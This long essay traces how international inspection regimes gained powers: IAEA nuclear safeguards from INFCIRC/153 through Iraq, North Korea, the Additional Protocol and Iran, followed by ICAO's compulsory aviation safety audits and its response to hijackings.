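INFCIRC/153 gave inspectors more material to check than the earlier rules had, but less freedom in checking it. Inspectors had been entitled to enter large plants at all times, but now had access only to agreed strategic points. Before a special inspection, the agency now had to consult the state and normally get its consent, whereas under INFCIRC/66 it could act first and inform the Board later. The state could also reject individual inspectors, and the agency could request only the information it needed.

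The new agreements also banned fewer military uses. Under INFCIRC/66, states had promised not to use safeguarded items for any military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses, such as submarine reactors, so INFCIRC/153 lets a state take material out of safeguards for those uses after making an arrangement with the agency. The full procedures in INFCIRC/153 begin only once uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so they don't cover mines and ore processing.

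Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, attribute these gaps to compromises among governments that disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be. The treaty had promised that safeguards would not hamper economic development. Fairness was also an issue, because the nuclear-weapon states had no duty to accept the same burden. They later volunteered some of their plants for inspection, partly to experience that burden, but they chose which ones and could withdraw them.

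The bargain seems defensible for its time. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that some limits were essential in 1970 to make the system affordable and technically sound. They report no significant diversion of material under the treaty's safeguards agreements, which suggests that accountancy protected declared stocks well. But a government that wanted a bomb had little reason to divert material from an inspected plant if it could build a hidden one.

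### Why inspectors hardly looked for hidden sites

INFCIRC/153 gives the agency a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to *all* nuclear material in peaceful activities. On a plain reading, this includes material a state has failed to declare. Specialists now distinguish the correctness of a declaration (the listed material is where the state says it is) from its completeness (the state has left nothing out). Before 1991, inspectors focused almost entirely on checking correctness.

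The agency realized that states might cheat this way. In setting its timeliness goals, it assumed that a state might already have secret plants ready to process stolen material. Inspectors hoped to catch the theft at declared sites, through missing material or unexplained activity. This could not work against a secret programme entirely separate from the declared one. Carlson and colleagues explain that officials thought inspectors' existing methods would find no trace of such a programme. They quote an earlier judgment that no one would accept "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" in search of secret facilities. Officials expected governments with intelligence services to find such sites and tell the agency.

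The special inspection might have filled the gap, but Rosenthal and colleagues write that people came to see it as confrontational and thought a Director General should request one only with a compelling case. The agency also learned about new plants late. Its standard arrangements required states to provide design information as early as possible, but the deadline was only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A state could therefore nearly finish a secret plant without breaking its agreement. The agency could recheck a plant's design later, but it rarely did.

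Routine then reinforced these habits. Bytchkov and Carlson, in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, describe how the staff turned the broad aim of INFCIRC/153 into a practical test of whether inspectors could detect in time the loss of one significant quantity from a given facility. The agency planned its inspections around this test and, from the early 1980s, evaluated its own performance by it, so an inspector could meet every target without asking what else was in the country.

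Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the text and these habits, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The distinction mattered in practice once Iraq's hidden programme came to light in 1991, because the Board could change the agency's habits under the existing agreements, but wider routine access would need new consent from each state.

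## How nuclear inspectors gained access after Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors had visited its declared facilities for years, but they did not detect its weapons programme until after it lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council set out the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, which gave the agency much wider rights in Iraq than any safeguards agreement did. The resolution's terms applied only to Iraq, and the IAEA's members then spent six years deciding how much of that access other states should accept.

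### What the old rules had hidden

At Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. Rosenthal and colleagues report that, in nearby buildings inspectors had never entered, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium from uranium they had secretly irradiated, and had built and tested equipment for enriching uranium. Larger plants elsewhere in the country, some unfinished, included two for electromagnetic enrichment (which uses magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight), one for gas centrifuges, and one for developing and making nuclear weapons.

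Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but the rules had also made much of the programme easy to hide. Inspectors on a routine visit had to stay at the agreed strategic points and could not enter the building next door. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium ore concentrate that it did not have to report. Workshops that made centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to declare them. The foreign companies that sold it equipment had no duty to tell the agency. Iraq also had no firm obligation yet to report several large plants still under construction.

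The inspectors in Iraq also tried methods new to the agency. They wiped surfaces and had laboratories analyse single particles from the swabs, which can show what materials have been processed nearby. Governments passed on intelligence that led teams to hidden equipment and documents. At least one government had suspected one of the enrichment sites before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that an earlier tip would have helped, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

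### What the Board could do under existing agreements

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told American senators in 1991 that inspections needed "sharper teeth". The main aim, according to the agency's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992), was to detect and gain access to nuclear activities that states should have declared. The secretariat started with steps that existing agreements seemed to allow, because the Board could approve those quickly.

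In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections. The secretariat specified in its paper that this right extended to undeclared sites. But the Board said it expected such inspections "only on rare occasions". Its decision did not mention intelligence from governments, which some members did not want the agency to use. Germany and Belgium objected to the omission, and Germany argued that the Director General could use information from any source after assessing it critically.

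The Board also brought forward the deadline for telling the agency about new plants. It called on states to give preliminary design information as soon as they decided to build, and a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. This rule, later known as modified Code 3.1, belongs to the detailed arrangements attached to each state's agreement, so each state still had to adapt its own.

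The secretariat had less success with trade in nuclear equipment. In January 1992 it proposed that states report exports, imports and production, and that inspectors check whether the equipment had reached its declared destination and stayed in use there. Governments objected to the cost and doubted that the checks would work. The Board's 1993 scheme was voluntary and covered only exports and imports of nuclear material and exports of listed equipment.

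Later in 1993 the secretariat started Programme 93+2, a review meant to produce proposals within two years. The secretariat ran field trials of environmental sampling in 12 countries, and its lawyers sorted the proposed measures by whether the agency already had authority for them. In June 1995 the Board took note of the Director General's plan to go ahead with the measures that needed no new authority. Inspectors could now take environmental samples wherever they already had access, under a clause in INFCIRC/153 that let them use "other objective methods" once these had proved technically feasible.

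That March, the Board had stated more broadly that safeguards should verify that states' declarations were both correct and complete. This was a fairly clear case of reinterpretation, since the text of the agreements stayed the same.

### North Korea refuses a special inspection

Within a year, North Korea tested the agency's reaffirmed right to carry out special inspections. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single run. Samples from its equipment indicated several runs. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two disguised structures near the reprocessing plant that appeared to hold radioactive waste. Tests on the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

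North Korea said the structures were military and refused to let inspectors in. Blix formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused that too. The Board then demanded immediate action, the first time it had used that power. North Korea rejected the demand and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply, without success. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the plants at the site under IAEA supervision, in exchange for benefits.

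Rosenthal and colleagues argue that the agency did its part by detecting the discrepancy, investigating it and reporting the breach. That seems fair. By acting on American satellite images, the Board also settled in practice a question it had avoided in 1992. But a special inspection still depended on the host government letting inspectors in. The only earlier one was in Romania, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

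South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1991 after running a secret weapons programme, let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary. The inspectors' questions about a test shaft and an abandoned laboratory helped persuade it to admit in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Both countries had the same type of agreement, and the difference in access came from their governments.

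### Why the other measures needed new consent

In February 1995 the secretariat put two views of its powers to the Board. The first was that the agency had a duty to verify that states had hidden nothing, so the agreements must imply whatever powers that duty required. The International Court of Justice used similar reasoning for the UN in 1949. The second view was that the agreements had to state each power explicitly.

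Spain leaned towards the first view and suggested that the Board or the General Conference could issue a declaration interpreting the agreements. Egypt preferred a restrictive reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said that any measure beyond the agreements needed an explicit and voluntary commitment from the states concerned. According to the second volume by Rosenthal and colleagues, the secretariat also advised caution, because each safeguards agreement was a contract between the agency and a state, which the agency could not interpret alone. States could voluntarily permit extra measures, but they could also withdraw that permission, so the secretariat wanted a more stable arrangement.

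Barnett and Finnemore's theory that officials expand their own organizations fits only part of this history. The officials proposed nearly all the new powers, but they declined to claim the most intrusive ones by reinterpreting their existing authority, although at least one government had offered them a way to do so.

The Board set up a committee open to all members, which met from July 1996 to April 1997. It began with a draft by the secretariat, and its chairman wrote three more. On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540).

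### What states resisted and what they cut

Many governments worried about the burden on their industries. Brazil pointed out that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which might become subject to inspection. Germany feared that the agency would look like an "international police force". Developing countries expected the new inspections to take money from technical assistance, the part of the agency's work they valued most.

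Countries brought up fairness even more often. When the Board discussed the secretariat's draft in June 1996, 28 of the 32 countries that spoke raised the question of whether all states would have to accept the new measures. India and Pakistan, which were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had agreements covering only particular items, refused to be included. The United States, Britain and France offered to accept some measures at home. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Protocol could not have passed without such offers from the nuclear-weapon states.

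Much of the credit for inspectors' wider access has gone to American pressure. The researcher Oliver Meier writes that Germany stalled until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Kohl. Iraq's secret programme had also convinced nearly everyone that the inspection system needed repair, and the country's defeat left it unable to influence the debate.

Governments removed several proposals along the way:

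- The United States wanted states to report trade in dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The proposal disappeared before the committee met.
- The secretariat had asked for descriptions of commercial, industrial and military sites near nuclear ones. It dropped this request in May 1995, along with a specific reference to nuclear research at universities.
- Exporters would report sales of listed equipment, but importers would not have to report purchases routinely, and inspectors would not systematically check either.

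Some governments also said their constitutions limited what they could demand from private companies or property owners. In response, the committee required only "every reasonable effort" from the state in several of these cases.

### What the Additional Protocol lets inspectors see

A state with the Protocol in force declares much more than before. It describes research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it uses no nuclear material, the buildings on each nuclear site, its uranium mines and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It also reports the manufacture and export of specified nuclear equipment. The agency can compare these declarations with each other and with outside information, so a state hiding a programme has to keep its account consistent with many more facts.

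The visits that go with the declaration are called complementary access. On a nuclear site, inspectors can ask to see any building to check for hidden nuclear material or activities, which closes the gap that Iraq used at Tuwaitha. At a factory or research laboratory without nuclear material, they need a question or inconsistency to resolve, and they normally have to give the state a chance to explain it first. They cannot use these visits to check every declaration routinely.

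| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that use it | Also mines, fuel-cycle research, buildings on nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of listed equipment |
| Access on a nuclear site | Agreed strategic points, during routine inspections | Any place on the site |
| Access to mines and closed-down plants | No routine access to mines; limited checks at closed plants | Access to check for undeclared material or confirm that a plant is closed |
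| Access to workshops and research laboratories without nuclear material | Special inspection only | Access to resolve a question or inconsistency |
| Access elsewhere in the country | Special inspection only | Environmental sampling at a place the agency names, or nearby if the state cannot provide access |
| Usual notice | A day or a week for routine inspections, depending on the plant | 24 hours, or two hours for a place on a site that inspectors are already visiting |

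The European Union had asked for 24 hours' notice of every complementary visit. The exception allowing two hours' notice matters because people can clean out a room or move equipment overnight. In exceptional cases, the notice can be less than two hours.

Under managed access, a state may restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, safety, physical security or information that would help someone build a weapon. For example, the state might cover a control panel or set the inspectors' route through a building. But the restrictions must let the agency satisfy itself that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The agency's expert advisers had recommended borrowing managed access from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

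Inspectors may take swabs, soil or water at a particular location, but they cannot sample a wide area to look for unknown nuclear plants until the Board has approved the technique and procedures. According to NTI (2021), a nuclear security non-profit, the Protocol also requires states to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year and to let them use satellite communications. The visas matter because inspectors who had to apply for a new one before each trip couldn't arrive unexpectedly.

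### Who joined, and who did not

The Board's approval of the model protocol did not bind any state. Each government has to conclude its own protocol and usually get it through its parliament. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows how much the pace varied. Australia's protocol took effect in December 1997, three months after it signed. Armenia signed in the same month as Australia, but its protocol did not take effect until 2004. Andorra's took effect almost eleven years after it signed. A joint protocol took effect for Austria and twelve other EU countries without nuclear weapons on one day in April 2004.

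By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had adopted a protocol, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force was 136 in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the IAEA counted 137 for 2024 and 138 as of 30 June 2025. It reached 140 by June 2026, according to a Board statement by Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna. The total grew by an average of between three and four states a year from 2009 to 2023, and has grown by fewer than two a year since. These totals exclude the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India, which have their own, quite different protocols.

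The latest four countries to join the Additional Protocol were Timor-Leste, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia, none of which has a nuclear industry. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had still not joined in June 2026. Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force. Argentina and Brazil point to the joint agency through which they inspect each other, and Egypt objects to taking on more duties while Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

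The agency's members have repeatedly accepted this freedom to refuse. A 2021 General Conference resolution, quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, calls concluding a protocol "the sovereign decision of any State". At the end of 2024, 45 states had a comprehensive agreement in force but no protocol. The agency can report that these states' declared material stayed in peaceful use, but it cannot give the same assurance that they have no undeclared material.

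After a country joins, the agency reaches what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities, only after evaluating the country as a whole. The agency had reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to a 2026 EU statement published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

Making the Additional Protocol voluntary probably made agreement possible in 1997, since governments that objected could let the text pass without accepting it themselves. But a government with something to hide can decline the inspections most likely to find it. Exporters can put some pressure on holdouts by selling sensitive technology only to countries that have a protocol, but this has little effect on a country that doesn't need to buy.

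### The dispute over the state-level concept

Once inspectors could assess a whole country, the secretariat began to plan inspections around the country as a whole, an approach called the state-level concept. Analysts list the ways a state could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how quickly the state could complete each one, then choose the inspections most likely to detect any attempt. Under the older method, similar plants received similar inspections whatever country they were in.

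Under the older method, inspectors put a lot of effort into countries such as Japan, Canada and Germany, which had many plants but gave little cause for suspicion. The agency's advisers had already suggested in 1993 that it accept fewer routine inspections of spent fuel in return for a better ability to find secret reprocessing. Supporters of the state-level concept argue that it applies the same principle and uses only rights the agency already has.

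Russia led the opposition from about 2012, and Brazil, Argentina and Iran shared many of its concerns. Critics objected that officials had developed the approach without clear approval from the governing bodies. They also feared that judging a state as a whole would allow political bias and unreliable intelligence to influence decisions, so that two countries with the same plants might be treated differently. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, responded with reports in 2013 and 2014, assuring members that the approach created no new rights or obligations and that the agency would rely on objective factors. The Board took note of the second report, which allowed the work to continue without a formal endorsement.

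The supporters have the better legal argument, because INFCIRC/153 already let the agency consider a country's fuel cycle when deciding how much to inspect. The critics had a stronger case about procedure, since a secretariat that decides where to send inspectors, and on what evidence, gains influence even if its legal powers stay the same. The EU still felt the need to express support for the concept at the Board in 2026.

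### How inspectors lost access in Iran

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003, after its secret nuclear work was exposed. It applied the Protocol voluntarily without ratifying it, and stopped in early 2006 when the Board sent its case to the Security Council. It resumed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran told the agency that it would stop applying the Protocol's measures on the 23rd, according to a timeline by the broadcaster KVIA.

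Iran has also refused for years to apply the 1992 rule on early design information, although the agency holds that a state cannot drop it unilaterally. In September 2025, the *U.S. Statement* (2025) called on Iran to apply both the rule and the Protocol. Late notice can leave inspectors unable to check a plant. Iran declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

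Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in that campaign, and inspectors have not been back to them. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, told the Board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The IAEA (2026) reported that by June it could exercise its safeguards rights only at the Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was also the only place inspectors visited in the quarter before the Board's November meeting.

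The agency last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium, enriched to as much as 60 percent, at 440.9 kilograms. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since June 2025.

Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It said it would resume its safeguards obligations once conditions allowed. Its fear of further attacks is credible after two rounds of strikes. But the agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", according to a report quoted in Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully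 cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

In 2021, Iran ended the access it had given inspectors under the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified. The inspections it has blocked since the bombing are required by its comprehensive safeguards agreement, in force since 1974.

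## How aviation safety audits became compulsory

In 1998, ICAO's members agreed that every one of them would undergo regular audits of how it supervises aviation safety. ICAO's Assembly made the audits compulsory by resolution, without amending the Chicago Convention. A year earlier, by contrast, the IAEA's members had left each state free to refuse the Additional Protocol.

### Standards that nobody checked

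Article 38 of the Convention, quoted in ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019), requires states that depart from an ICAO standard to give "immediate notification". When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days to report this. ICAO therefore depended on governments to report their own shortcomings. A government could stay silent out of embarrassment or because it had too few experts to notice the gap, and ICAO had no inspectors to find out.

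A government has little reason to object to a standard if nobody will check whether it complies, which may help explain why new standards met so little resistance. Assad Kotaite, president of ICAO's Council, said in 1998 that states had never disapproved one, according to Graham Warwick, who covered that year's Assembly for *Flight International*.

Yet governments relied on one another's compliance. The Convention obliges members to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates and licences, provided the issuing country certifies that it meets the standards. Until 1991, the US Department of Transportation accepted a foreign airline's home licence as evidence that it could fly safely, according to *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. In effect, American officials assumed that every government that had signed the Convention complied with it.

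### The United States starts assessing foreign regulators

According to an order by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency's programme for assessing foreign aviation authorities originated with the 1990 crash of a foreign airliner in New York. In August 1991 the FAA began visiting countries whose airlines had applied to fly to the United States. It assessed each country's aviation authority, not the airline, against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). A year later it made these visits a formal policy.

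Nine of the first 15 countries fell short. The FAA found authorities with no airworthiness inspectors, no aviation regulations or no technical experts to certify airlines. The Department of Transportation refused new airlines from these countries, although it later admitted one airline after the FAA approved another arrangement for overseeing it. Airlines that already had US licences could generally keep flying. FAA officials thought these airlines had established safety records and worried that foreign governments might retaliate against American carriers.

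The GAO considered the checks on these airlines too light. In January 1992, for example, Canada told the FAA that it had suspended Boeing 727 flights by TAESA, a Mexican airline, as an immediate threat to safety. The FAA took two and a half months to alert its other field offices that handled the airline's American flights. Between February and April, TAESA had four serious incidents in the United States, including a takeoff in which the plane barely cleared the treetops.

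The sanction later became stricter. Under a policy published in 1995, when a country's regulator fails the assessment, the FAA freezes the country's flights to the United States at their existing level while the two governments discuss the problems. If the country does not fix them in a reasonable time, the FAA can recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke its airlines' permits. The FAA also began publishing its results in 1994, according to slides in FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2018).

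### From voluntary audits to compulsory ones

Delegates at ICAO's 1992 Assembly had also raised concerns that some states could not supervise their airlines, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)* (2024), an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. ICAO responded with a voluntary programme in which experts assessed how participating states licensed personnel and supervised flight operations and airworthiness, then offered advice and training. Participation was "not without obligations" once a state had started (ICAO, 1997).

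By October 1998, 85 states had asked for an assessment and ICAO had carried out 70. Kotaite concluded that governments failed to follow the standards because they were badly informed or lacked money or suitable laws, not because they lacked the will. But 100 of ICAO's 185 members had not asked for an assessment, and governments with something to hide were presumably less likely to volunteer.

In his foreword to ICAO's strategic plan, Kotaite argued that the organization "needs to be empowered" to check how states applied the standards and to carry out regular inspections. In November 1997, aviation directors from 145 states met in Montreal and agreed to make the audits mandatory. FlightGlobal reported that they refused to create a blacklist like the American one because they doubted governments would support ICAO listing its own members. They also kept audits of airports and air traffic control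 voluntary.

The Assembly approved the compulsory programme on 2 October 1998. Its Resolution A32-11 called for "regular, mandatory, systematic and harmonized" audits of every member. The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began on 1 January 1999, with a budget of $5 million for three years, or about $27,000 per state. Kotaite said that nobody had questioned the budget and that the Assembly had adopted all its resolutions by consensus.

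American and European regulators wanted ICAO to take over the unpopular job of inspecting aviation safety in other countries. "Instead of us being the bad guys, Icao will take that role," a regulator at the European Commission told FlightGlobal. Governments that had resented foreign inspectors could expect ICAO to treat every country alike and to help fix safety problems. The ICAO Assembly also agreed that members should use the results only for safety purposes, which FlightGlobal described as a precaution against commercial exploitation.

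A common audit also spared states some repeated inspections by foreign authorities, but this benefit was limited because the United States and the Commission both kept their own checks. In ICAO's *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025), the Council was still asking for closer coordination to reduce the burden of repetitive audits.

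Warwick reports that ICAO itself initiated the move to compulsory audits, which supports the view that international organizations seek more work for themselves. But American policy had made refusal less attractive, since a country that kept ICAO's auditors out could still face auditors from the FAA. The role of crisis is less clear here than in the Iraq case, because eight years passed between the New York crash and the resolution, and the crash mattered mainly because it led a powerful state to act alone. ICAO now describes the programme as a response to an increase in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s.

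### How an audit works

The state first gives ICAO information about its aviation industry, its rules and any differences from the standards. Auditors then normally visit the national authorities and work through a list of "protocol questions", which numbered 790 in the 2020 edition. Each question belongs to one of eight audit areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation, and to one of eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the average scores for each element across 159 states:

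| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, facilities and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules in line with ICAO's standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system | Authorities with clear tasks and enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Trained technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
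| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information for those staff | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections after that | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The state has to show that it complies. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. The state has 45 days to comment on the draft report. It also submits a corrective action plan, which ICAO can accept or reject. ICAO closes a finding only after verifying that the state has fixed every deficiency in it. ICAO's experts can check a new law or written procedure from headquarters, but they generally have to visit to confirm that the state's inspectors are doing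 their work.

For the most urgent failures, ICAO issues a "significant safety concern" to warn of an immediate risk to international flights. It shares unresolved concerns with other governments and the public.

The overall result is the effective implementation score:

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, for instance because it makes no aircraft. Of the remaining 700, 400 concern the first five elements and 300 the last three. If the country satisfies 340 of the first group and 150 of the second, its score is 490 ÷ 700, or 70 percent. If it then adopts regulations that resolve 35 findings in the first group, its score rises to 525 ÷ 700, or 75 percent, even though its inspectors supervise airlines no better than before. ICAO also scores the last three elements separately, and that score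 would stay at 50 percent.

Similarly, the worldwide average score rose by 9.6 percentage points on the first five elements between 2014 and 2024, but by only 3.7 on the last three. States have found it easier to write rules and train staff than to keep checking airlines and make them correct faults.

### Wider audits and more publicity

The first compulsory audits covered three of the Convention's technical annexes: personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2001 the Assembly decided to add air traffic services, accident investigation and airports. The Council then postponed this expansion to start broader audits in 2005, according to a 2004 ICAO paper. The new audits covered all the safety-related annexes, of which the Council's 2025 draft resolution lists 15. Subjects that governments had kept voluntary in 1997 became compulsory within eight years, again without a treaty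 amendment. ICAO also modelled its later security audits on the safety programme. The IMO now audits maritime administrations.

Warwick reported in 1998 that ICAO could publish audit results after six months, but outsiders saw little of them for years. From 2005 ICAO made full reports available to all member governments. Then six major accidents in August and September of that year killed more people than all the accidents of 2004. Opening ICAO's conference of aviation directors in March 2006, the speaker called them a reminder that deficiencies found by auditors since 1999 remained.

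Directors from 153 states agreed at the conference to post audit results on ICAO's public website (Kotaite, 2006, *No room for complacency*). Each state still had to consent, and 87 of 189 had done so by the end of 2006, according to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation (2007). For the next round of audits, most countries chose to release only a one-page chart of their results (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Going Public Again*). The public can now compare countries' scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*, but the detailed findings remain on a site restricted to governments and some regional safety bodies.

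The 2005 accidents are a better example of a crisis enlarging a mandate than the 1990 crash. Governments had already accepted the audits. The accidents gave them a reason to make the audits public, and they agreed to do so within months.

### What the scores reveal about safety

The global average audit score rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent at the end of 2024. Omobola (2026) reported that it had reached 70.4 percent by April 2026 and that Nigeria had raised its score from 70.23 to 91.45 percent. Accident investigation was the weakest audit area in 2024, at 56.1 percent, and only 44 percent of states had an independent investigation authority. Just over 60 percent of audited states had an effective system for meeting the original duty to report differences.

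Western and Central Africa raised its average score for qualified personnel from 34.5 to 61.0 percent in ten years. But it scored only 35.7 percent on resolving safety issues, compared with 70.5 percent in the European and North Atlantic region. In North America, Central America and the Caribbean, average scores fell on five of the eight elements.

ICAO also compared successive audits of the same states. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO treats this as evidence that the programme improves oversight, but that seems too favourable a reading when 44 percent of the scores fell. Scores also change when ICAO revises its questions. Some scores are old, and in ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's new head, Serkan Simitcioglu, suggested exploring a limit on how long audit results should count.

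The evidence on accidents is weaker. ICAO took the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, applied it to the growth in traffic since then, and found that the actual number of accidents was well below this projection. But the projection assumes that the accident rate would have stopped falling without the audits. Aircraft and navigation technology also improved, as ICAO acknowledges. The comparison doesn't separate countries with high scores from those with low ones, so it can't show whether better oversight, as the auditors measure it, prevents crashes. It plausibly does, since a regulator without inspectors is unlikely to notice a badly maintained aircraft.

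### Who acts on a bad result

Compulsory audits still depend on the state's cooperation. The Council's 2025 draft resolution urged members to accept them "as much as practicable". States had ten activities postponed between 2022 and 2024. From 1999 to the end of 2024, ICAO audited 187 of its 193 members, all except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. ICAO's budget also limits its audits. In 2025 it carried out only 20 activities, which produced 2,862 findings, and it closed 985 findings.

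Critics objected as early as 1997 that ICAO had no way to punish a state that kept ignoring the standards. Kotaite opposed sanctions on principle, arguing that "boycotting a country will not make its airspace safe". He preferred pressure and technical help. But governments with large aviation markets do impose sanctions, using ICAO's standards to decide when to do so.

According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the American programme assesses countries on the same eight critical elements. After assessing Costa Rica in October 2018, the FAA withdrew the top rating the country had held since 1996. Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing American routes but not add new ones, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

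The European Union goes further and bans airlines. In June 2026 its list contained 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose authorities it judged unable to oversee them properly, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). The same update removed all of Kyrgyzstan's airlines because of the country's progress over 20 years. The European Commission reported that only 8 percent of Europeans surveyed said they would still book with a listed airline, so an airline on the list can lose passengers even on routes outside Europe.

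The European Commission also says that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. The Commission is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but governments whose airlines want European passengers do have an incentive to improve. That incentive is much weaker for countries whose airlines fly only at home or to neighbours that impose no bans. A poor ICAO score does not automatically trigger a penalty either, because American and European officials make their own assessments and answer to their own governments.

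## How aviation security audits followed hijackings and 9/11

ICAO's members later accepted compulsory audits of aviation security as well, meaning protection against deliberate attacks rather than accidents. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which founded ICAO, did not address attacks on civil aircraft. Its drafters "could hardly have foreseen" hijackers and terrorists, according to ICAO's *Legal Instruments related to Aviation Security*. ICAO began serious work on security when hijackings multiplied around 1970, but its members did not agree to regular audits until after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

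### Treaties against hijackers

ICAO's lawyers started work on crimes aboard aircraft in 1953, long before the problem was urgent, and states adopted the Tokyo Convention in 1963. The convention mainly settled which country could try a crime committed in flight. It also required governments to help return control of a hijacked plane to its captain, but did not require them to punish the hijacker.

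Hijackers seized five aircraft in 1967. From 1968 to 1970, there were 151 hijackings and attempted hijackings, according to ICAO's *Hijacked Pilots Urge UN Action*. ICAO counted 118 seizures of aircraft and 14 cases of sabotage or armed attack in 1969 and 1970.

On 21 February 1970, bombs exploded on two European airliners, and one crashed, killing all 47 people on board. The Commonwealth traces ICAO's extraordinary Assembly in Montreal that June to the two bombings. It was the second emergency meeting in ICAO's history, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *ICAO Emergency Meeting to Consider Measures to Assure Aviation Security*.

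In September 1970, Palestinian hijackers seized several more airliners and blew them up on the ground, including a Pan Am Boeing 747 in Cairo. Three months later, 77 states met in The Hague and agreed on a treaty requiring parties to make hijacking a serious crime and either prosecute or extradite any hijacker they found. The Montreal Convention of 1971 did the same for bombings and other sabotage. Pilots lobbied hard for ratification. That November, an American pilots' union hired a 747 and flew nearly 300 UN personnel to Montreal to hear from more than 30 crew members whose planes had been hijacked.

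| Treaty | Subject | Adopted | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Convention | Crimes and other acts on board | September 1963 | December 1969 | Over 6 years |
| Hague Convention | Hijacking | December 1970 | October 1971 | 10 months |
| Montreal Convention | Sabotage of aircraft | September 1971 | January 1973 | 16 months |
| Plastic explosives convention | Making explosives easier to detect | March 1991 | June 1998 | Over 7 years |
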